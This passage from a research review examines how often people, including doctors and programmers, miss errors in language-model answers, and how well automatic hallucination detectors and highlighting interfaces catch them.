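Nahar and colleagues instructed the models to make minor alterations believable and major ones noticeable. Readers missed more of the minor ones, which partly confirmed that the models had followed the instructions. The experiments can't show that small errors are naturally harder to spot, or how common such errors are in ordinary answers. They are more informative about whether warnings and search results help with each kind of error.

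The study by Pang and colleagues is circular in another way, because it defines elusive errors as the ones that most of the judges missed, so the label can't explain why they missed them. The instruction to make bold guesses probably also produced more claims that nobody could confirm or refute from the picture.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that errors induced by researchers inevitably differ from those in real conversations between people and models. It provides a collection of errors from such conversations, but the collection is meant for testing detection software, not readers.

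Errors were also unusually common in both studies by Nahar and colleagues, where two thirds of the answers were false. People generally catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Participants in the first study had to rate the accuracy of every answer and spent about 43 seconds on each. Someone skimming a chatbot's reply might catch less than 28.56 percent of similar alterations.

All these errors changed or added words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also tested omissions, in step-by-step explanations of a model's reasoning. Participants found omissions the hardest flaw to detect, which is early support for the prediction that readers notice missing information less often than wrong words. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as those who read sound reasoning.

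None of the three main experiments measured harm. The questions in the 2025 study included Napoleon's height, how to prevent someone from choking during a seizure, and how to sober up quickly. A minor change to the seizure advice could injure someone, but adding a foot and a half to Napoleon's height would not. The published averages combine these questions, so they can't show whether readers miss harmful errors more often than harmless ones. To find out, researchers could ask doctors to grade the harm each altered answer might do and then compare detection rates across the grades.

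In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's responses and measured how much of it appeared in, or influenced, the work that users submitted. This comes closer to measuring consequences than accuracy ratings do, because an error that a user copies into finished work can mislead people outside the experiment.

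### Errors that models made unprompted

The best evidence on unplanted errors in text comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models also explained their answers, and were not told to include errors. In the first experiment, 122 people estimated the probability that each answer was right.

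Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored 0.589 for GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM2 and 0.592 for GPT-4o. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.746 and 0.781.

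The percentages from the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues give an AUC of about 0.64 for minor alterations and 0.78 for major ones. By this rough comparison, readers found the models' own errors at least as hard to recognise as errors written to be subtle. The questions may explain much of this. Most participants did not know enough to answer the exam questions, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, which may have produced errors that were unusually hard to recognise.

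In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They got better at this when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, for example when an uncertain answer began with "I am not sure". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent wording and citations strongly influence how people evaluate answers and can hide factual errors.

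Errors that models make on their own can also be easy to spot. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they judged descriptions written by a small vision model. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error.

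Participants judged 84.29 percent of all sentences correctly. For sentences with errors, accuracy was 90.88 percent when the error concerned a relation, 89.30 percent for an object and 86.18 percent for an attribute, but these differences were not statistically significant. Since all three figures are above the overall average, participants must have done worse on sentences without errors, rejecting roughly a fifth of them.

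These detection rates are high partly because Zhu and colleagues picked sentences that clearly contained an error, though the model had made those errors without being told to. Participants had also just seen the picture, while the people judging exam answers had nothing similar to check against.

Within about a tenth of a second, participants' brains responded more strongly to wrong words they caught than to correct words. Wrong words they accepted didn't produce this stronger response, so some missed errors may never register at all, unlike those in the Moses experiments.

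Trust in a chatbot may also affect what people notice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong and better when it was right.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues that came closer to real decisions. Members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did no better than people who used their ordinary resources, and worse than the models did alone. The models made the errors themselves. The result doesn't show how many of these errors participants missed, because participants could also have gone wrong by leaving out a symptom or ignoring good advice.

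## Experiments with doctors, programmers and other professionals

Professionals know their subject and where to look things up, so they should catch more of a model's errors than ordinary readers. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDHALU*, compared 30 people who had a degree in health or medicine with 30 who had no medical background. Both groups judged the same 500 answers to health questions. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, and each answer went to three people from each group. False answers made up about three quarters of the collection. GPT-3.5 had written them under instructions to sound plausible but be incorrect.

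The results are given as macro-F1, a score that combines two rates. Precision is the share of a reader's "false" verdicts that are right, and recall is the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Agarwal and colleagues used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false answers and for sound ones. A perfect reader would score 1. A reader who called every answer false would be right about 74 percent of the time but would score only 0.43, because the F1 for sound answers would be 0. A reader who tossed a coin for each answer would score about 0.47.

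| Source of the questions | Medical training | No medical training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (written by medical experts) | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| MedicationQA (asked by the public) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| LiveQA (asked by the public) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Medical training helped with all three question sets, though somewhat less with LiveQA, where people without it did no better than guessing. The questions in MedicationQA also came from the public, so consumer questions in general can't explain why training helped less. LiveQA questions are much longer, averaging 42 words compared with about 7 in MedicationQA. In one, an airport worker with shingles describes meeting hundreds of people a day and asks when it is safe to go back to work. An answer that is sound in general could be wrong for that person. But LiveQA probably supplied only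 about 60 of the 500 answers, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

Fourteen of the 30 "experts" had only an undergraduate degree, so practising doctors might have done better. The experts also said they looked up answers on websites such as those of UpToDate and Britain's National Health Service, so their scores reflect checking as well as knowledge.

The labels are another weakness. One answer is labeled a hallucination because it tells someone with a broken eardrum that hydrogen peroxide "can damage you" without saying how. That answer is evasive rather than false, so a doctor who accepted it would not have missed a false claim. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83 for the experts' agreement with the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' results. Kappa cannot exceed the share of items on which two raters agree, and the experts judged only 59 to 81 percent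 of the answers correctly.

GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 0.56 on the same task, about as well as people without medical training. It was better at detecting self-contradictions than other errors. The paper doesn't break down people's results by type of error, so it can't show which errors medical training helps people detect.

### Automation bias

Participants in that study knew that they were looking for errors, whereas a doctor who consults a model at work is looking for a diagnosis and may not check the answer at all. Automation bias can therefore reduce the advantage of expertise.

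Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together studies of overreliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without independently verifying it). They explained both by how people divide their attention. On this view, someone with several things to watch pays less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling.

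*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because software recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs and software that normally warns about them gives no warning. An omission in a generated summary is different, since it is something missing from the text, but it can cause an error of omission if, for example, the summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't look for it.

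Human factors researchers also describe the opposite problem, disuse, in which people stop using a system that could help them, often because it has raised too many false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Accuracy with correct and wrong advice

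*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

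Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions contained no generated text, so persuasive writing can't have caused the drop.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3 percent with the partly faulty set.

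These averages understate the effect of an error because they cover all six cases, and only three had faulty advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 62 percent on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the advice.

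The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA is built on the model Llama 4 Scout, and it searches medical texts and cites them. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own.

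The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with CORA's advice. Based on the paper's counts, CORA answered correctly in 644 of the 736 decisions, and in those the physicians' accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent. In the other 92, which were harder to begin with, CORA's wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 52 to 34 percent.

| Participants | Without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
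|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors in Pakistan (score for reasoning) | – | 84.9% | About 62% |
| Dermatology physicians, questions CORA got right | 73% | 90% | – |
| Dermatology physicians, questions CORA got wrong | 52% | – | 34% |

Two smaller pieces of evidence are consistent with this. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosing autism were right in 62.5 percent of cases when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made participants less accurate than they were with no recommendations.

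The size of the drop depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. In the mammogram study, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of those given to the faulty-advice group were. Doctors who met that many errors in daily work would presumably stop trusting the system. A better system would make fewer errors, but each one might be easier to miss.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that gives some idea of what happens when an AI system is rarely wrong. The system, which analyses microscope images and isn't a chatbot, was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the system's error. That is 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of those in which the system was wrong. The 10 percent rate is low compared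 with the other studies. One likely reason is that pathologists could check the system's suggestion against the image.

### Does expertise protect doctors?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that doctors largely resisted wrong advice. The researchers first asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An image model suggested an answer, and for some participants GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images, wrote an explanation. When the suggestion was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points among participants who saw the written explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 points for people who saw only the prediction and its confidence score.

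Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, calls expertise a firewall. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead researcher says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

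But these physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, because without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can adopt a false suggestion without lowering his score, so the physicians could have often deferred to the AI even though their accuracy stayed flat.

Xu and colleagues tried to deal with the difference between the tasks by also giving the harder one to 320 medical students. The students were more often "deferential" than the physicians, meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem, because a physician who ignored the AI could still look deferential. If he had an 11.5 percent chance of being right on each image, and the AI was wrong on two or three of his 12 images, he would have a 69 to 78 percent chance of getting all of those two or three wrong. The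 comparison with students supports the idea that expertise helps, but the mammogram study is stronger evidence because its readers were accurate enough for the effect of wrong advice to be visible.

When physicians see the AI's suggestion may also matter. If they saw it, with a written explanation, before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Their final accuracy, after a second look at the image, did not depend on the order. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier evidence that such measures reduce overreliance.

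### Citations and explanations

The dermatology study with CORA comes closest to showing which wrong answers experts accept. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues then examined the cases in which a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

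A false answer with a convincing source is a subtle error even for a specialist. But these figures come from few cases, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A wrong answer that a textbook appears to support may be more believable even without the citation. Physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may also have read the source more generously, despite being told to judge support separately. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer with different citations.

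Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 77 percent of cases with apparent support and 34 percent without. They abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 65 percent of cases with apparent support and 8 percent without. If a switch to correct advice counts as a hit and a switch away from a right answer as a false alarm, sensitivity was about 0.3 with apparent support and 1.0 without. Citations seem to have made the physicians more willing to change their minds without making them better at judging when to. However, with 48 cases of wrong advice, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

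In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation. Those who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

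When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases when shown a list of alternatives, compared with 25 to 31 percent when shown a single diagnosis and 30 percent when shown a step-by-step explanation. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct, which made less difference than the format.

The three formats were wrong on different cases, though, and each was wrong on no more than seven of the 20. A radiologist could also have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. Some of the benefit of step-by-step explanations may have come from better advice, since that format was right on 80 percent of the cases, compared with 75 percent for the single diagnosis and 65 percent for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally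 wrong, the advantage of step-by-step explanations disappeared.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which is plausible as a general rule. If checking takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis, a fluent explanation may only give the doctor another reason to agree. None of these trials directly measured how much work checking took.

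### Rejecting sound advice

Professionals also ignore correct model output. In the CORA study, physicians who had answered wrongly failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases, or about 36 percent. Physicians who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer at almost the same rate, in 17 of 48 cases. There were more missed corrections because the system was usually right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 brought no statistically significant improvement, although the model performed strongly on its own, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis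 whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These results may mean that physicians rejected good advice, but a physician may instead have asked the model a poor question and never received the advice it gave researchers. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a more direct form of distrust called algorithm aversion, in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It reports that roughly 75 percent of studies find this effect and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

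The same doctor can show both overreliance and aversion, and may accept a wrong answer in one case and reject a right one in the next. Warning him to trust the system less would make him accept fewer wrong answers, but could also make him reject more answers that would have corrected his mistakes. He needs information that helps him judge the answer in each case.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were calculated from the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher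 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because these doctors saw the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

### Programmers

There is much less evidence on programmers. No experiment seems to have planted different types of bug in generated code and reported how many of each type programmers caught. The closest studies examined the security of code that people wrote with a model's help.

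*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several such experiments. Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those who used an early OpenAI coding model produced less secure code on four of the five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people working on a single task in C, so the effect may depend heavily on the task. Both studies examined the finished program, so they can't show whether a participant overlooked the model's mistake or added their own.

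Security holes are a good example of silent failures, because a program that has one usually still does what its user expects. *Helpful or Harmful?* points out that a repair can pass all the tests while the vulnerability remains, so a programmer who relies on those tests gets no warning.

Professional programmers also have reason to distrust such tools. Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use a plugin that flagged vulnerabilities in their own production code and proposed fixes. Only 18 percent of the alerts and 25 percent of the fixes were useful without significant problems. Developers would have been right to ignore most of the alerts, but false alarms lead to disuse, and a developer who ignores the tool could miss a real vulnerability.

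In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) proposes several reasons why reviewers miss faults. One is the loss of a safeguard, the need to understand unfamiliar code before changing it. A change made by hand without that understanding will fail, but a reviewer can approve a generated change they don't understand if it passes its automated tests. This sounds right, but Spinellis cites no experiment on it. Researchers could test it by asking reviewers to explain or modify changes they had just approved.

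Reviewers then have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis thinks they overestimate it. He cites experiments in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. Those experiments did not involve code. Participants in the study by Perry and colleagues also had misplaced confidence, which fits his argument, although it concerned security rather than how well they understood their programs.

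Like Willison, Spinellis thinks the plausible look of generated code hides its faults. He argues that a colleague's mistake is more likely to stand out, because the reviewer may think differently from the colleague. To test this, experimenters would have to give reviewers equally serious faults from people and models without revealing the source, since knowing it might influence the reviewers.

Automation bias, the remaining reason Spinellis gives, has the most experimental support, but mainly from fields such as aviation and medicine. His examples from code review are a duplicated routine (an error of commission) and a missing test (an error of omission). He expects junior programmers to be at greater risk. The mammogram study makes that plausible, but an experienced programmer has no single image to compare with the suggestion.

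An experiment with models as reviewers shows why the type of bug would matter in a study of people. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes Python functions with one planted bug each, some of which are wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The model could spot a flat tax rate where the law has brackets, because the arithmetic looked wrong. When a function used the wrong method to calculate interest rates between two known points, the model raised a different concern in all five reviews and called the method correct.

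Another function divided an insurance premium by 365 days, even in a leap year. If a customer paid £3,660 for a leap year and cancelled after 100 days, the function would charge £1,002.74 instead of £1,000. The code runs and the amount looks reasonable. Even a skilled programmer would have little reason to question the 365 unless they had worked in insurance.

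## What automatic detectors and highlighting catch

Software that checks a model's output can help even a skilled reader if it catches errors the reader misses. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, and the reader and a detector would each find 50 of them. If their misses are unrelated, about 25 errors get past both. If the detector flags only the errors the reader would find anyway, 50 get through and the detector adds nothing. If it flags exactly the other 50, none get through.

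To measure how many errors both readers and detectors miss, researchers would have to test both on the same errors. Few detector studies seem to do this, but some report how often the software missed each type of error, and research on readers suggests which of those types people also miss.

### How the main detectors work

Some detectors compare an answer with a source, such as the article that a model summarised. They divide the answer into sentences, claims or single words and estimate whether the source supports each one. If the model worked without a source, the detector has to find one. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant material, looks for false or unverifiable content and marks the corresponding words in the answer. Its developers report that it was more accurate than humans when the retrieved material was good. Detectors that rely on a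 source will pass a false statement that the source also makes, and flag a true one that the source leaves out. They also miss omissions, such as a safety warning left out of a checklist, because they check only what the answer contains.

Other detectors ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement, as *SelfCheckGPT* does. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, it is

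H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. If it answers 1912 five times, 1913 three times and 1915 twice, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is unreliable on this question. If it answers 1913 all ten times, H is 0, and the detector raises no alarm even if the bridge opened in 1912. Belikova and Rykov therefore call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". Readers may well share this blind spot when a falsehood is widespread, because a model can repeat a common misconception every time and many readers will already believe it. The method can also raise false alarms. Asked to name an Italian composer, a model might answer Verdi, Puccini and Rossini in turn, all of them correct.

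A second model can also act as a judge, taking the question and answer, sometimes with a source, and returning a verdict or a list of suspect passages. This works on the output of any model, even one whose internals are secret. But the judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it checks, or may accept false claims that are plausibly worded. In the *MEDHALU* study, for example, GPT-4 recognised false medical answers only about as well as people without medical training.

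The remaining detectors use signals from inside the model, such as its activations or the probability it gave to each word. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these signals that accompany false answers. Many probes need no source text to check against, but developers can build them only for models whose internals they can access, and a probe built for one version of a model may not work on the next. These signals don't directly measure whether a statement is true, so a falsehood the model states confidently may look much like a fact.

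### Contradictions and additions

*RAGTruth* (2024) presents a widely used collection of nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote from supplied documents. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. Human annotators marked the words that the documents did not support and labeled each error as either a conflict, which contradicts the source, or baseless information, which adds something to it. Each type is further divided into evident errors, which are explicit, and subtle ones, which depend on implication or nuance, making four labels in total.

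The table gives an invented example of each. The source is a notice that reads, "The library will close on 3 May. The council expects repairs to take two weeks."

| Label | Sentence in a summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The library will close on 13 May. | The date is wrong. |
| Subtle conflict | The council has promised to finish the repairs in two weeks. | An expectation has become a promise. |
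| Evident baseless information | The repairs will cost £40,000. | The notice gives no cost. |
| Subtle baseless information | The council is worried about the building. | The notice mentions repairs but no worry. |

These labels describe how an error looks to an annotator who has the source. Someone who reads only the summary cannot notice the wrong date, so nearly every reader may miss an error labeled evident in this collection.

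Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, tested how well a detector finds each type. They hid one word of an answer at a time and had a small language model search the source for the word that best fitted the gap. The match score adds two similarities, each at most 1, and the detector flagged any word that scored below 0.68. The table shows the share of erroneous characters that it flagged.

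| Type of error | Answers to questions | News summaries | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | None in the data | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Whether an error contradicted the source affected detection far more than whether it was subtle. An invented cost has no counterpart in the source, so nothing there fits the gap well. A contradiction usually concerns something the source discusses, and much of the surrounding wording matches.

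According to one source, a pharmacists' association opposed laws that would require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in executions by lethal injection. The model wrote that the association had "urged" laws prohibiting participation. The detector correctly matched "urged" with "oppose" but gave the pair a score of 0.787 and missed the error. Yamada and Arase attribute this to the similar wording around the two words.

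The failure resembles the partial matching behind the Moses illusion, in which readers miss a wrong word because enough of the sentence fits. If the resemblance holds, this detector is weakest on errors that readers also tend to miss, and the two together would catch fewer errors than their separate detection rates suggest. Some of these errors could do serious harm. The negations that most concerned Asgari and colleagues in clinical notes contradict the source, as does a summary that calls a blood pressure of 177 normal.

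However, the figures understate how well the detector catches contradictions, because of how the annotators marked them. In one answer, a model mixed up which employers two American employment laws cover, and the annotators marked a 30-word passage. Most of those words also appear in the source. The detector flagged "twenty", a number the model had made up, but that word is only 6 of the passage's nearly 200 characters. A detector could therefore flag exactly the right word and still get a very low score.

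The detector's higher detection rate for subtle additions is also misleading, because 84 percent of them by length were in answers to questions, where it did best, compared with 68 percent of evident additions. If both kinds had the same mix of tasks, the rate for subtle additions would have been about 74 percent, slightly lower than for evident ones. In news summaries, the detector found evident additions more often than subtle ones. The figure for subtle conflicts is based on only 339 characters, or a few sentences.

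Yamada and Arase's detector had high detection rates, but nearly six in ten of the characters it flagged were in text that the annotators had not marked as wrong. LettuceDetect, another detector trained on the same collection, was more selective on answers to questions. It found 62 percent of the erroneous text there, compared with 83 percent for Yamada and Arase's detector, but only a third of the text it flagged was a false alarm. Yamada and Arase give results by type of error only for their own detector, so it is unclear whether the others also do poorly on contradictions.

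### Larger errors and self-contradictions

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested signals inside a model and found that more severe errors were easier to detect. The researchers wrote questions with numerical answers in three subjects, which were multiplying two numbers (such as 46 × 53), dating a historical event and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. They gave the model Llama 3.1 8B each question with a ready-made answer and recorded how it processed them. They made answers wrong by adding or subtracting a whole number, which was smallest at level 1 and largest at level 3, so severity here means distance from the correct answer rather than harm.

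One of the measures, the hidden score, describes how spread out the model's activations are:

Hidden score = (1/m) × ln det(HHᵀ)

H is a table with one row of activations for each of the m words or word fragments. The determinant, det, grows as the rows become longer and point in more varied directions. Earlier research had linked this larger spread to hallucinations. The attention score instead measures how much the model relates each word to itself rather than to earlier words.

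The table shows the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, for whichever of these two measures did better at level 3.

| Subject | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| History | Attention score | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting | Attention score | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | Attention score | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

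Detection improved with the size of the error in every row, but the subject made a larger difference. The model presumably had some basis for judging a product such as 46 × 53, but it could learn the torque of a particular pump only from the manual, so even a large error, such as 63 instead of 36, might not stand out. The published values are the best from any of the model's 32 layers, so someone who had to choose a layer in advance would probably get worse results.

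When the researchers mixed the subjects, the measures did little better than guessing, because their values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely solved this by comparing each answer with copies in which they had changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. This raised the AUC of the hidden score for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The method works well for whole numbers, but a sentence about a vomiting patient has no obvious set of altered copies to compare it with.

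The study also included responses that contradicted themselves by giving several different numbers in a row. Most readers would presumably notice this at once, but the hidden score and the attention score nearly always rated these responses less suspicious than correct ones, with AUCs of 0.03 and 0.08 over the three subjects. A third measure, matrix entropy, detected them almost perfectly but was close to guessing on wrong answers from the mixed subjects. People and some detectors would therefore miss different errors, so a reader could catch some that those detectors miss.

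### New tasks and disputed labels

A detector's score on familiar material poorly predicts its performance elsewhere. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compared seven detectors on 6,461 texts from six tasks, including translation, biography and summarising. A version of Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth data reached an F1 of 0.87 for marking hallucinated words in RAGTruth's answers to questions, but only 0.37 when the questions came without a source document. GPT-5-mini, which received instructions but no special training, varied less, from 0.40 to 0.60. Huang and Lane conclude that subtle unsupported content remains difficult for even the most capable detector to find.

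Some of the variation reflects how common errors were. PsiloQA, a detector that tended to flag too much, scored 0.55 on a set of summaries of which 91 percent contained errors, but 0.07 on answers in which only about 4 percent of the words were wrong. Where errors are rare, as in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, a detector like this would have readers check a lot of correct text.

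People disagree about which words are wrong, so a low score doesn't always mean poor detection. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator's marks like a detector's output, against the majority view of the other annotators. The average character-level F1 was only 0.65. They used English data from the competition in which the UCSC team reported better-than-human accuracy, so that claim may be less impressive than it sounds.

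### Highlighted passages

Even an accurate detector helps only if readers respond well to its flags. *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early interface that highlights suspect passages in ChatGPT's answers. The interface used GPT-3.5 to write each answer, then prompted the same model to find errors in it, list sources and rate the answer's accuracy from 0 to 100.

On 128 test questions, the system flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63 percent) and 28 of the 90 correct ones (31 percent), so more than half of its flags were false alarms. It also showed an overall confidence score, which averaged 82.4 for wrong answers and 83.8 for correct ones, too small a difference to help a reader. Ninety percent of that score came from the model's assessments of its own answer, and the rest from how many of the web addresses it gave were working.

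Leiser and colleagues did not measure whether highlighting helped people detect errors. The 17 users they surveyed said they were less critical of statements presented as facts in HILL than in ChatGPT, with averages of 3.8 for HILL and 5.1 for ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. The researchers recognise that this is dangerous. Readers may assume that a passage without a highlight has been checked, although the system missed more than a third of the wrong answers.

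Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested highlighting based on errors that human fact-checkers had labelled in advance, so a detector's mistakes could not affect the results. They asked 148 employees of their company, IBM, to imagine they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which 43 percent of the claims were false on average, and could open the person's Wikipedia page. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. Five groups each saw a different version of the text.

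| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 3.22 |
| False passages highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True passages highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False passages removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False passages made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Highlighting the false passages did not help. People who saw these highlights did somewhat worse than those who saw no marks, and they opened the Wikipedia page for fewer of the biographies (37 percent, compared with 58 percent). The paper doesn't report either difference as statistically significant. If both are real, some readers may have relied on the highlights instead of checking, and then misread what they meant. Do and Geyer describe an earlier experiment in which users wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

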